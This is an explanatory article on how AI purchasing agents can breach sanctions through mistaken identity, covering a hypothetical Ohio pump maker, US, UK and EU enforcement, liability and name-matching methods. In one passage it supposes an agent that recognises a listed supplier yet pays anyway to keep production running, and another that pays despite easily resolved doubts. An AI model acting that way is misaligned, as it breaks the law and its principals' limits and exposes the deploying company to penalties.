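# How mistaken identity can lead AI agents to breach sanctions and other legal prohibitions

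## Sanctions, AI agents and the problem of knowing who the other party is

Governments and international bodies use economic sanctions to forbid dealings with particular countries, companies or people. Many sanctions work through published lists. Once an authority lists a person, company or ship, everyone under its jurisdiction must stop paying, supplying or otherwise dealing with that party, so obeying the law depends on knowing who the other party is. Compliance staff and screening software have long checked this, and now AI agents have to as well. These agents are systems built on a language model that act through tools, such as payment, purchasing or email software.

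A hypothetical case shows how an agent can get this wrong. A pump maker in Ohio uses an agent to restock parts. The production manager asks it to reorder 400 shaft seals for no more than $20,000, with delivery within three weeks. The usual supplier has none in stock, so the agent searches the web and finds a firm called Jelvano Hydraulics, which offers the right part at a fair price. The agent's standing instructions include a line about sanctions, so it enters "Jelvano Hydraulics" in a search tool that returns only very close matches. The tool finds none, so the agent records the supplier as clear, places the order and pays $18,400.

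The US sanctions list has an entry for Zhelvano Gidravlika, a manufacturer that writes its name in Cyrillic at home. The same name can appear in English as Jelvano Hydraulics, because "Zh" and "J" are two ways of writing the same Cyrillic letter and "gidravlika" is Russian for hydraulics. The pump maker that paid Jelvano Hydraulics has therefore paid a listed party.

### Who issues the lists and what they forbid

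The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* combines the names that the Council's sanctions committees have listed. The March 2025 version contains 684 individuals and 193 entities. Member states must carry out the measures attached to each name, so a UN listing applies to an ordinary company through its own country's law.

In the United States, the main issuer is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), includes thousands of names as well as ships and aircraft. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), US citizens and permanent residents must comply wherever they are, as must everyone in the country and every company incorporated there. The pump maker must therefore comply even though it is small and not a bank.

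The EU lists parties through regulations that apply directly in every member state. *What types of sanctions are in place*, from the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), directs users to a database where they can download the combined list. Britain ran two lists until 28 January 2026, when the Foreign Office's UK Sanctions List became the only one. The UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026* tells firms to switch their software to that list because the old Treasury list is no longer updated. An agent that still searches the Treasury list will miss everyone Britain has listed since the change.

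These lists overlap but are inconsistent. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenSanctions Pairs* that one person may appear on several lists under different transliterations and with different details. They used OpenSanctions, a database that combines 293 sources from 45 jurisdictions. Screening tools often also cover lists from related areas of law, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which is part of export control. The prohibitions vary from list to list, but a buyer or seller always has to determine whether the other party is the one listed.

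The most sweeping of the common measures is the asset freeze, which US law calls blocking. The Council of the EU's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024), a set of non-binding recommendations, describes the two parts of an EU freeze. Anyone holding a listed party's money or property must freeze it, and nobody may make funds or economic resources available to that party without authorisation. Paying for goods counts as making funds available, and so does returning money held under an earlier contract, so an agent can breach the ban by issuing a refund. The ban also generally covers selling goods to a listed party, even at a fair price. It extends to funds and assets that reach a listed company indirectly, according to the European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*.

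Freezing funds does not change who owns them. Under the US rules, a bank must move blocked funds into a separate interest-bearing account and report to OFAC within ten business days. A freeze can also make a mistaken payment hard to undo. A buyer who sends money to a frozen account in the EU and then says it was a mistake needs an authorisation to get it back, so that the authority can check the claim. If Jelvano banks in a country that does not apply the sanctions, nobody will freeze the $18,400, and Jelvano can spend it.

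### What a list entry contains

A sanctions list entry is meant to let strangers recognise the listed party. OFAC's entries can include full and former names, known aliases, nationalities, dates and places of birth, passport and tax numbers, business registration numbers and addresses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the list provides such details "to the extent known", and listed parties seldom help to supply them.

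Sanctions list entries vary in how much identifying detail they give. In the May 2026 copy of the *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2026), the entry for a Sudanese militia commander, listed that February, gives a name, one alias, a nationality and a rank. The fields for date of birth, passport, national identity number and address are all marked "na", for not available. Another entry gives two birth dates fifteen years apart. The UN sorts aliases into "good quality", which are enough to identify someone, and "low quality", which probably are not on their own. Many low-quality aliases are nicknames or single names. A third entry has fourteen good-quality aliases, most of them spellings of one Arabic name, and two possible dates of birth.

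Sparse records are normal across sanctions lists and related public registers. In the data that Smith and colleagues released from these sources, the median record has five filled fields, and fewer than one in seven includes an alias. The law places the risk from these gaps largely on whoever is about to make a payment. The Council of the EU states that a shortage of identifiers "cannot justify dealings with a designated person or entity".

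Suppose that Zhelvano's entry has the Cyrillic name, one Latin spelling, a city and a company registration number, but not the spelling "Jelvano". Comparing registration numbers would have shown whether the supplier was Zhelvano, but the supplier's website did not give a number and the agent did not ask for one.

### How an agent's position differs from a screening desk's

Many products called "agents" share a common design. A language model reads its instructions, chooses an action such as a web search or a payment, receives the result, and repeats the cycle until it judges the task complete. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) reports that the shopping and selling agents that retailers, marketplaces and travel firms have built with Claude, Anthropic's language model, all run in this kind of loop.

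AI purchasing agents are already on the market. In October 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works for professionals and small business owners and, among other things, buys business supplies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026). The app opened as a research preview for subscribers to two of Anthropic's paid plans (Anthropic, 2026). At larger firms, agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

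Banks divide the work differently. Screening means comparing a customer or counterparty with sanctions lists before or during dealings. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how a bank does it. Software compares customers with the lists and flags possible matches, almost all of them false. A first-level analyst then compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry under a written policy, and passes any match they cannot clear to a second-level investigator. None of these people chose the customer or has a delivery date to meet. They start from a customer file and can ask for more documents, such as the birth certificate, driving licence or company registration papers that OFAC suggests.

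The pump maker's agent found the supplier on the open web and knew it only by the name on its site. The agent then judged the match and paid, all in one run meant to order seals. In a company with separate departments, the buyer, the compliance officer and the accounts clerk each have a chance to notice what the others missed. An AI with access to email, procurement and payment systems can collapse such controls into a single identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026).

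Companies can require a person to approve some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Duvo automates enterprise operations across legacy systems with Claude*, an account of one business customer, describes agents that check delivery on fifty purchase orders, look up contract terms, decide whether to correct or escalate a discrepancy, and send the emails, all in one session. High-risk actions need human approval. This helps only if the system detects the risk, and an order below the spending limit from a supplier already marked clear does not look risky. Duvo's agents also save a person's decisions for future runs. If that person approved a supplier after mistaking it for another company, the mistake would carry over to every later order.

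The pump maker's bank provides a second check. Banks and payment firms are also prohibited from processing payments for sanctioned parties, and *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) describes the automated systems that compare names and addresses in payment messages with the sanctions lists. But the bank's software works on what the agent typed. If the payment message reads "Jelvano Hydraulics", the software has to match the same spelling that the first search failed to match, and with less context. A better matching tool might still catch it, but the buyer cannot rely on that.

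### Terms for errors of identity

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records or mentions refer to the same real person or organisation. In this case, it means deciding whether the Jelvano Hydraulics on the website is the Zhelvano Gidravlika on the list. The agent never considered that question because its search did not return the list entry. A looser search would have raised an alert, which is a possible match. Someone then either clears the alert, after judging that the match is a different party, or escalates it to an investigator.

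The agent missed a match by treating a listed party as unlisted, which statisticians call a false negative. The opposite error is a false match, in which two different parties are taken for one. Suppose the agent mistook an unrelated Italian firm, Zelvano Idraulica of Brescia, for the listed manufacturer and refused to buy from it. That would be a false match and, because one of the two is listed, also a false positive. Such errors do harm. The Council of the EU gives the example of a refugee who needs a bank account to receive welfare payments, and recommends letting people in that position open one while the authorities investigate. An agent therefore cannot solve its problem by refusing every supplier whose name resembles a listed one.

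Recall is the share of true matches that a system finds, and the miss rate is the share it fails to find. Huyut created artificial customers from real list entries and ran them through a fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences in spelling. When the customer's name was exactly as listed, the search found all 200. When the name was a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, it found 138 of 200, a recall of 69 percent and a miss rate of 31 percent. The search raised no alert on the list entries for the other 62, so an analyst would not have seen those matches.

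A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its papers name someone else. Suppose Zhelvano belongs to a man who is on the list, and he also owns Tarvesk Trading, a reseller of seals that is on no list and has an unremarkable website. If the agent had bought from Tarvesk, even a perfect name search would have found no match.

The case and its variations contain the three sources of error that matter most:

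- **Variant names:** one party goes by several spellings, scripts, translations or aliases, and the search misses the one at hand.
- **Namesakes:** different parties share a name or nearly share one, and the agent takes one for another.
- **Hidden ownership:** a listed party stands behind a company that no list names, though the law may treat that company as blocked all the same, as the US 50 percent rule does when blocked persons own half of it or more.

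Allowing for variant names makes it harder to exclude namesakes, because the size of a spelling difference is a poor guide to whether two names belong to the same party. In Allen and Hatfield's test pairs, "NPC International" and "N.P.C. Int'l" are the same company, but "NVC International" is a different one. Even identical names don't prove that two records refer to the same person. Smith and colleagues found two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, with different fathers and identity numbers. A rule-based matching program scored the pair at 0.98, close to its maximum. Namesakes can also lead to a breach. If the agent had looked up Jelvano in a company register, found the Brescia firm and mistaken its clean record for the supplier's, it would have paid with more confidence.

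### Breach by mistake and breach by intent

An agent can make any of these errors without having a bad goal. The production manager wanted seals, and the agent tried to get them. It was instructed to respect sanctions and tried to comply, but it relied on a single search. Even an agent trained never to pay a listed party would have paid Jelvano, because it would not have thought Jelvano was one.

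Another agent might find the Zhelvano entry, conclude that the two companies are the same, and pay anyway because the production line will stop without the seals. The payment would be identical, and the listed company would gain as much from it. But the two agents have different beliefs when they pay, so they need different remedies. The knowing agent already has the facts and needs a stronger disposition to obey the rule, or a barrier that it cannot cross. A reviewer might also catch it by finding the match in its log, followed by the payment. The mistaken agent's log shows a search with no results and a supplier marked clear, just as the log of a lawful purchase would.

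US civil liability for sanctions breaches can be strict, so the pump maker could be penalised for its agent's breach even if no one knew of it. Knowledge still affects how severely the authorities respond, because OFAC considers whether a violation was wilful or reckless and, as a separate factor, whether there was awareness of the conduct.

Neither of the two agents illustrates recklessness. Suppose that the invoice asks for payment to a bank in Zhelvano's home city, and that the agent has seen the listed name somewhere in its results. It notes the coincidence but pays because the search found no match. The agent does not know that it is paying a listed party, but it has doubts that it could easily resolve by asking for the registration number. A careful employee would hold the payment and tell a colleague which identity is in doubt and why. The Council of the EU similarly recommends that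 businesses unsure of a customer's identity use every available source to establish it, and inform the national authorities if they are still unsure.

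## When a mistake about identity breaks the law

The Ohio pump maker broke US law when its agent paid Jelvano, even though nobody at the company knew who Jelvano was. British authorities can fine a company for the same kind of mistake. EU law excuses a company that did not know whom it was paying and had no reasonable cause to suspect it.

### What each regime requires the payer to know

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties. A typical penalty clause, reproduced on the trade regulation site CustomsMobile, allows a civil penalty against "any person who violates" a prohibition and does not mention knowledge. A criminal conviction requires that the person acted "willfully" and can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

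In a 2025 case against IPI, a firm accused of indirect dealings with a sanctioned Russian oligarch, OFAC restated that civil liability is strict. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*, OFAC added that it will consider a defence of reliance on legal advice only if the adviser had all the relevant facts. A company that relied on an AI agent's clearance of a supplier would presumably be no better placed if the agent knew only the supplier's name.

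Courts have set some limits on these penalties. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas cancelled a $2 million penalty against ExxonMobil because OFAC had not given fair notice that its rule covered contracts that a listed executive signed for an unlisted company. That argument would not help the pump maker, because the rule against paying a listed company is clear and the agent's mistake was about a fact.

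Criminal liability would require much more. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, warn that prosecutors can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, for example when a company knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties and deliberately avoids screening them. The pump maker did tell its agent to screen, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company deliberately avoided finding out who it was dealing with.

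Britain adopted strict civil liability for sanctions breaches on 15 June 2022. Before then, the *Policing and Crime Act 2017* let the Treasury fine only someone who "knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect" the breach. The Treasury must still show on the balance of probabilities that a breach occurred, but it now ignores any requirement of knowledge, suspicion or belief. Those requirements still matter in a prosecution.

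The UK Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) can impose a fine of up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is higher. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026) reports that OFSI wants to double both figures. Since February 2026, a company can reduce its fine by up to 70 percent, including 30 percentage points for disclosing the breach and cooperating. OFSI has fined Bank of Scotland over a payment account whose holder's name was spelled differently in the holder's passport and on the sanctions list.

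National authorities enforce EU sanctions, but the regulations themselves contain a defence. Regulation 269/2014, which freezes the assets of people and companies listed over Russia's actions against Ukraine, exempts anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would infringe it. In its June 2024 amendments to the Russia sanctions, the Council of the EU clarified that a company cannot use this defence if it failed to do appropriate due diligence, such as simple checks.

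Suppose a German manufacturer had used the same agent and paid a company on the EU list, and its staff did not know the company was listed. A regulator could still argue that a single search for near-exact spellings was not appropriate due diligence. The agent's log could also count against the manufacturer. If the listed name appeared in the search results, the manufacturer arguably had cause to suspect a breach, even if no employee had read the log.

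EU Directive 2024/1226 sets minimum rules for sanctions crimes, which member states had to put into national law by 20 May 2025. It requires them to criminalise intentional breaches and, for trade in military and dual-use goods, serious negligence. An honest mistake over ordinary shaft seals would therefore not be a crime under the directive, though a country may adopt stricter rules. Member states may also exempt payments worth less than €10,000. The directive makes a company liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed "a person under its authority" to commit the crime for the company's benefit. That wording fits an AI agent badly, because an agent is not a person and courts have no settled way to decide what it intended.

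### How OFAC sets a penalty

Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), OFAC can close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal finding of violation without a fine, impose a civil penalty or refer the case for prosecution. It chooses by weighing eleven factors, including wilfulness, awareness, harm to the aims of the sanctions, the company's size and experience, its compliance programme and its response to the breach.

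If OFAC decides to impose a fine, it first determines whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation. It gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct. It then checks whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure, which broadly means reporting the breach before any government agency learned of it. These two findings determine the base amount of the fine.

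The statutory maximum under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure comes from OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It still applies because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data needed for a 2026 increase, as Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told federal agencies. For the pump maker's single payment of $18,400, the base amounts would be:

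| | Company disclosed the breach voluntarily | OFAC learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the payment: $9,200 | Amount from a fixed schedule: $25,000 |
| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum: $188,850 | Statutory maximum: $377,700 |

The schedule works in steps, and every transaction from $10,000 up to $25,000 has a base amount of $25,000.

OFAC then adjusts the base amount. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation in five years, or up to $6,250 on a base of $25,000. If the company did not disclose the breach voluntarily but cooperated substantially, OFAC takes off 25 to 40 percent, or up to $10,000 on the same base. It sets no fixed percentage for a good compliance programme or for fixing the problem, and can raise the penalty if either was poor. OFAC sends the company a notice of the proposed penalty and considers the company's reply,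 though many cases end in a settlement.

An agent that repeats a mistake can multiply these sums, because OFAC counts each violation separately. If the pump maker's agent saved Jelvano as a cleared supplier and made twenty such payments before anyone noticed, the base amount for a non-egregious, undisclosed case would be $500,000.

Voluntary disclosure would cut that to $184,000, but a report does not count as voluntary if a bank has blocked or rejected the payment and reported it to OFAC as required, even if the company's own report arrived first. The report must also be complete, or become so within a reasonable time, which would be difficult if the agent had kept no record of its searches. A disclosure also does not count if an individual at the company makes it without senior management's authority, so an agent that emailed OFAC on its own initiative would be unlikely to earn its company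 the reduction. It would do better to tell a manager, who could use the online portal announced in OFAC's *Launch of Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal* (2026).

### Where an honest mistake counts

How far OFAC makes allowance for an honest mistake about identity depends on how the mistake arose, as two settlements show.

The first involved a failure to match names. Apple's App Store sold apps from SIS, a company that OFAC had listed. According to 9to5Mac, Apple compared its developers with the new listings on the day they appeared, but its tool did not match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple collected $1,152,868 from customers over 54 months. In the 2019 settlement, OFAC treated the case as voluntarily disclosed and non-egregious, so the base penalty was half of those receipts, $576,434. Apple paid $466,912, about 19 percent less than the base penalty. The statutory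 maximum was over $74 million. OFAC still found reckless disregard, citing how long the violations lasted and several failures in Apple's compliance programme. Compliance Week reports that OFAC counted in Apple's favour how small the payments were compared with the company's total volume of transactions.

IMG Academy, a sports boarding school in Florida, did not screen its customers. For years it enrolled the children of two people whom OFAC had sanctioned over ties to a Mexican drug cartel. The parents gave full names that matched their entries on the sanctions list. In its February 2026 enforcement release, OFAC (2026) counted 89 apparent violations, made up of six enrolment agreements and 83 transactions. The school reported them as soon as it found out, but OFAC had already opened an investigation, so the disclosure did not count as voluntary. OFAC accepted that the school may not have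 known the parents were listed, but it still treated awareness as an aggravating factor because the school knew about the contracts and payments. IMG paid the full base penalty of $1,720,000, despite its clean record and cooperation.

The pump maker's case is closer to Apple's. Its agent screened the supplier but missed a spelling, and a single payment would be easier to excuse than 54 months of them. OFAC found recklessness in both earlier cases but still treated them as non-egregious, so the pump maker could reasonably expect to avoid the fines for egregious cases in the lower row. OFAC would still examine whether the company had warning signs and took minimal care. If the invoice named a bank in Zhelvano's home city, for example, the case would look worse.

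Delegating to an agent also makes a company's awareness harder to assess. OFAC looks mainly at what managers knew or should have known with reasonable diligence. It also examines whether a business process was designed to keep the company from knowing, or had a legitimate purpose and merely made it harder to know. Automated purchasing usually has a legitimate purpose, but a company that stopped its agent from recording doubtful matches would have trouble justifying that choice.

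A sound compliance programme is usually the best evidence of care, although OFAC has never required businesses in general to have one. In April 2026 it proposed its first binding duty to maintain a sanctions programme, for issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens whose value tracks a currency), according to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Proposes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act's Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). In the same proposal, FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, would count "effective use of artificial intelligence" in an issuer's favour when deciding on enforcement over its anti-money-laundering programme (DLA Piper, 2026). US officials therefore see AI partly as a compliance tool, but a company would have to show that its tool worked.

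When Britain's OFSI fined an Apple subsidiary £390,000, it indicated that relying only on vendors' databases and a counterparty's own assurances is unlikely to be adequate in higher-risk dealings, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches*. An agent that queries one commercial database and then asks the supplier whether it is sanctioned would be relying on little more than those two sources.

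### Who answers for the agent's payment

An authority can pursue the company that deployed an AI agent, the developer that built it, or the individual who gave the instruction. It cannot fine the agent itself, because the agent is not a legal person and owns nothing.

Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, expect US authorities to look first at the deploying company. The authorities consider who controlled the transaction, who had or could have had the relevant information, and who benefited. The pump maker funded the account, set the $20,000 limit and received the seals. Traditional agency law assumes that an agent consents to act for someone else, and it is unclear whether software can consent. Enzer and colleagues doubt that this will matter much to enforcers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, already recognises "electronic agents" that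 act without human review.

This is a forecast by defence lawyers, who in July 2026 still described the first enforcement action as a future event. But OFAC's position on employees supports it. Businesses asked OFAC to disregard "rogue employees" wherever a reasonable compliance programme existed, and OFAC refused. It considers the employee's position, how long the conduct lasted, who should have noticed and what controls were in place. A company would be unlikely to receive more lenient treatment for software that it had authorised to make payments.

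A developer is a less obvious target, but the IEEPA penalty clause also covers anyone who "causes" a violation. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case about digital asset services in which OFAC indicated that sanctions duties extend to user-experience decisions and technical configurations, even at a company that does not directly process transactions. A developer makes such a configuration choice when it sells a purchasing agent whose search tool is limited to near-exact spellings. A practical argument for holding the developer responsible is that it can correct the tool for every customer, while a small manufacturer may be unable even to test it.

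The precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because support staff in that case had repeatedly recommended software that disguises a user's location to get around the company's own blocks. *Sanctions 2026* (Connor, McAllister and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes OFAC's warnings to service providers who help sanctioned persons knowingly or through wilful blindness. A general-purpose model's failure to catch one transliteration involves neither knowledge nor wilful blindness. A developer that knew its tool missed common spellings and advertised it as a full sanctions check would be more exposed to liability.

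Contracts can shift the cost of a fine. Enzer and colleagues suggest indemnities, under which a vendor might reimburse the pump maker. OFAC would still pursue the pump maker, and the indemnity would be worth only as much as the vendor could pay. A sole trader is both the user and the deploying company. At the pump maker, the user is the production manager, an employee who asked for seals and never chose Jelvano. The phrase "any person" is broad enough to include the manager, but OFAC settled the Apple and IMG cases with the companies.

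In *Law-Following AI* (2025), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and that the law should impose duties directly on agents. They do not think this requires giving agents rights. They worry that replacing human employees with obedient software would remove an obstacle to lawbreaking, since employees sometimes refuse unlawful orders.

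In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems lack human-like intentions, so the law should apply objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind the systems responsible. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI.

Ayres and Balkin's approach is more useful for mistaken identity. A duty to refuse illegal payments would not have stopped the pump maker's agent. Under a standard of reasonable care, the question would be whether a careful buyer would have tried other spellings or asked for a registration number. The proposals are compatible if a law-following agent must also take care to find out whom it is dealing with.

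### Article 76(5) and an agent that clears alerts

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will limit what "obliged entities", such as banks, payment firms and certain professionals, can leave to automated systems. An ordinary manufacturer using a purchasing agent is not an obliged entity, so these limits won't apply to it.

The article permits obliged entities to make decisions through AI systems on three conditions. First, the systems may use only data that the business collected for customer due diligence. Second, decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", as quoted by Huyut, when they concern whether to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship, carry out an occasional transaction, or increase or reduce due diligence. Third, the customer must be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the outcome, with an exception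 for reports of suspicious activity.

Clearing a sanctions alert is not on that list. Suppose a bank's agent compares a new applicant with a sanctioned person of the same name, decides that they are different people and closes the alert. The decision to open the account still needs meaningful human intervention, but the article does not specify whether the employee must also review the cleared alert. An employee who sees only a file marked "no match" may approve the account without checking whether the agent identified the applicant correctly.

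There is a good argument that Article 76(5) should cover an agent's clearance of a customer. Checking customers against targeted financial sanctions is part of due diligence under the regulation, and human intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that, under data protection law, a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, an agent's clearance would fall under Article 76(5) when it effectively determines whether the customer is accepted. No court has yet applied that reasoning to the new article.

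The argument that Article 76(5) requires a human is weaker for payments. If an agent clears an alert on an existing customer's transfer, the bank releases the money without deciding anything about the relationship or the level of due diligence, so the article probably does not apply. It could apply if the agent cleared the customer's own name during a periodic check, because the bank would arguably be deciding to maintain the relationship. Even where the article does not require a human, the sanctions prohibition applies to the payment.

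### Other prohibitions that turn on identity

Export controls restrict where goods, software and technical information may go, and some apply to particular recipients. Sending controlled items to a party on the US Entity List generally requires a licence. If Jelvano were only on that list, buying its seals would usually be lawful, but emailing it a technical drawing for a custom part might not be, since sending technology abroad can count as an export. An agent that checks suppliers only before paying them could send the drawing without checking the recipient. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court held that the government can impose civil export penalties without proving knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a base penalty and adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors, much as OFAC does.

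Debarment excludes a company from public contracts, often after fraud or serious failures on earlier work. US federal agencies check bidders against exclusion records on SAM.gov, and the ban applies mainly to those agencies and their contractors. The pump maker could still buy from a debarred company for its own commercial production. If a public buyer's agent confuses two bidders with the same name, it may award a contract to an excluded company or deny the contract to an innocent one.

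A claimant can ask a court for a freezing order to stop a defendant from moving assets out of reach before judgment. In England, a bank that has notice of an order and knowingly helps the defendant breach it can be in contempt of court. But in *Customs and Excise Commissioners v Barclays Bank* (2006), the House of Lords held that a bank did not owe the claimant a duty of care to prevent payments from the frozen accounts, so it was not liable in negligence for letting them through by mistake. Freezing orders do not appear on sanctions lists, so a bank's payment agent will miss them unless staff enter the defendant's name and account details into the records it checks.

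## How records are matched to a sanctions list

Checking a name against a sanctions list usually takes five steps. Software cleans the name, selects list entries to compare with it, scores how similar each one is, and raises an alert if a score reaches a set threshold. A person or an AI agent then reviews the alert. The Ohio pump maker's agent never reached the review step because its search raised no alert on Zhelvano Gidravlika.

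### Cleaning the name and finding candidates

Cleaning removes differences that don't affect identity. The software puts names in lower case, strips punctuation and accents, and turns variants such as "Ltd" and "Limited" into one form. A tool that ignored capitals and full stops would have matched "SIS DOO" in Apple's records to the listed "SIS d.o.o." *Tuning the matching algorithm*, OpenSanctions' guide to its screening software, warns that the software's company matching is still particularly vulnerable to misspelled legal forms, such as "Lymited".

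A screening tool must either convert names in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters or compare them in the original script. OFAC includes non-Latin names in its enhanced data files, so a tool that loads a simpler file may not have Zhelvano's Cyrillic name.

The next step is the candidate search, which picks the list entries worth comparing. Comparing every possible pair of records takes a lot of computation. In *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the Canadian statisticians Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that two files of 100,000 records each would need ten billion comparisons. They suggested sorting records into groups, for example by how the surname sounds, and comparing only within each group. They called this "blocking", a term unrelated to the blocking of assets under sanctions.

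The program treats every pair it skips as a non-match. If two records of the same party fall into different groups, the program never scores them, so the log does not show a near miss. Soundex, a common code for how names sound, keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits. Jelvano becomes J415 and Zhelvano becomes Z415, so a search that only compares names with identical codes would never compare these two.

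A broader search could find the entry. The OpenSanctions search that Smith and colleagues describe indexes short runs of letters, along with passport, tax and phone numbers. If the runs are three letters long, Jelvano and Zhelvano share "elv", "lva", "van" and "ano", which should be enough to bring up the entry. A shared tax number would bring it up even if the names had nothing in common, so an agent has good reason to ask a supplier for its official numbers before searching.

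### Comparing two names

The software then scores each candidate. One of the most common measures is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-letter edits needed to turn one name into the other. Turning "Jelvano" into "Zhelvano" takes two edits, replacing the J with a Z and inserting an h. Turning "Hydraulics" into "Gidravlika" takes five more, for seven edits in total. The longer full name has 19 characters, including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 7/19, or 63 percent.

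Jaro-Winkler scores two names by the letters they share in roughly the same positions. "Jelvano" and "Zhelvano" share six letters in the same order. Their score is the average of 6/7 (the shared part of the first name), 6/8 (the shared part of the second) and 1 (because the order matches), which is 0.87. The method adds a bonus when names begin with the same letters, which these two don't. "Rafiq" and "Rafik", which differ only in the last letter, score 0.92 in an example from Salv, a screening software vendor.

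Token methods split names into words. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before measuring edit distance, so "Hydraulics Jelvano" matches "Jelvano Hydraulics" perfectly. Token set, as Allen and Hatfield explain, compares new strings built from the words both names share and keeps the best score. It would give "Zhelvano" and "Zhelvano Gidravlika" a perfect score because the longer name contains the shorter one. Neither method helps match Jelvano Hydraulics, which shares no complete word with the listed name.

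Phonetic methods compare codes such as Soundex. Here the digits agree but the first letters do not.

Zelvano Idraulica, the unrelated firm in Brescia, does better on these measures:

| Compared with Zhelvano Gidravlika | Jelvano Hydraulics (same company) | Zelvano Idraulica (unrelated firm) |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit distance, full name** | 7 edits, 63% similar | 4 edits, 79% similar |
| **Jaro-Winkler, first word** | 0.87 | 0.96 |
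| **Soundex, first word** | Different codes | Same code |

The innocent firm's name is closer to the manufacturer's listed name than the manufacturer's own English name is, so any threshold low enough to catch Jelvano would also flag the firm in Brescia. Software that allowed for Russian transliteration and translation could do better. OpenSanctions' default matcher uses name dictionaries, but according to its guide, errors are more likely when names are in different writing systems.

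### Setting the threshold

OFAC offers a free search tool with a slider for the minimum score. At 100 it returns only exact matches, and at 50 every name it rates at least 50 percent similar. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the score combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, and the tool compares both whole names and their parts. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 and advised users to repeat any tests they had run on the old version.

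The tool tolerates spelling differences only in the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). If an agent also enters a city or an identity number to be thorough, one wrong character in either could therefore exclude the right entry.

OFAC (2014) does not recommend a threshold because the facts of each search differ, and it tells users to choose one based on their own assessment of risk. OpenSanctions sets a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who have little tolerance for false positives. The appropriate threshold also depends on the algorithm. OpenSanctions suggests 0.5 for one of its older matchers, which produces lower scores. A developer who switched to that matcher and kept the threshold at 0.7 would lose true matches without seeing an error message.

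Choosing a poor matching method can also count against a company. The commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892* points out that OFAC has cited "fuzzy logic failures" at the money transfer firm MoneyGram and treated "weak algorithms" at the payment firm Payoneer as an aggravating factor.

### Weighing a name against other evidence

A similarity score measures how alike two names look. A reviewer needs to know how likely it is that they belong to the same party, which also depends on how common the name is and what else matches. Fellegi and Sunter's model combines this evidence using two probabilities for each field, such as a name or a birth date:

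- **m** is the probability that the field agrees if the two records describe the same person. Typing errors and changes of name push it below 1.
- **u** is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different people. It is high for sex and very low for a passport number.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-matching program, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. Agreement then has a weight of log₂(m/u), and each extra point of weight doubles the odds. A missing field has a weight of zero.

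Suppose a bank compares a new customer with one person on a sanctions list. Before it compares any details, the odds that they are the same person are 1 in 100,000, a weight of −16.6. If names agree for 95 percent of true matches (m = 0.95) and 0.1 percent of pairs of different people (u = 0.001), a matching name multiplies the odds by 950 and adds 9.9 to the weight. The probability that the customer is the listed person is still only about 0.9 percent, because so few customers are on the list.

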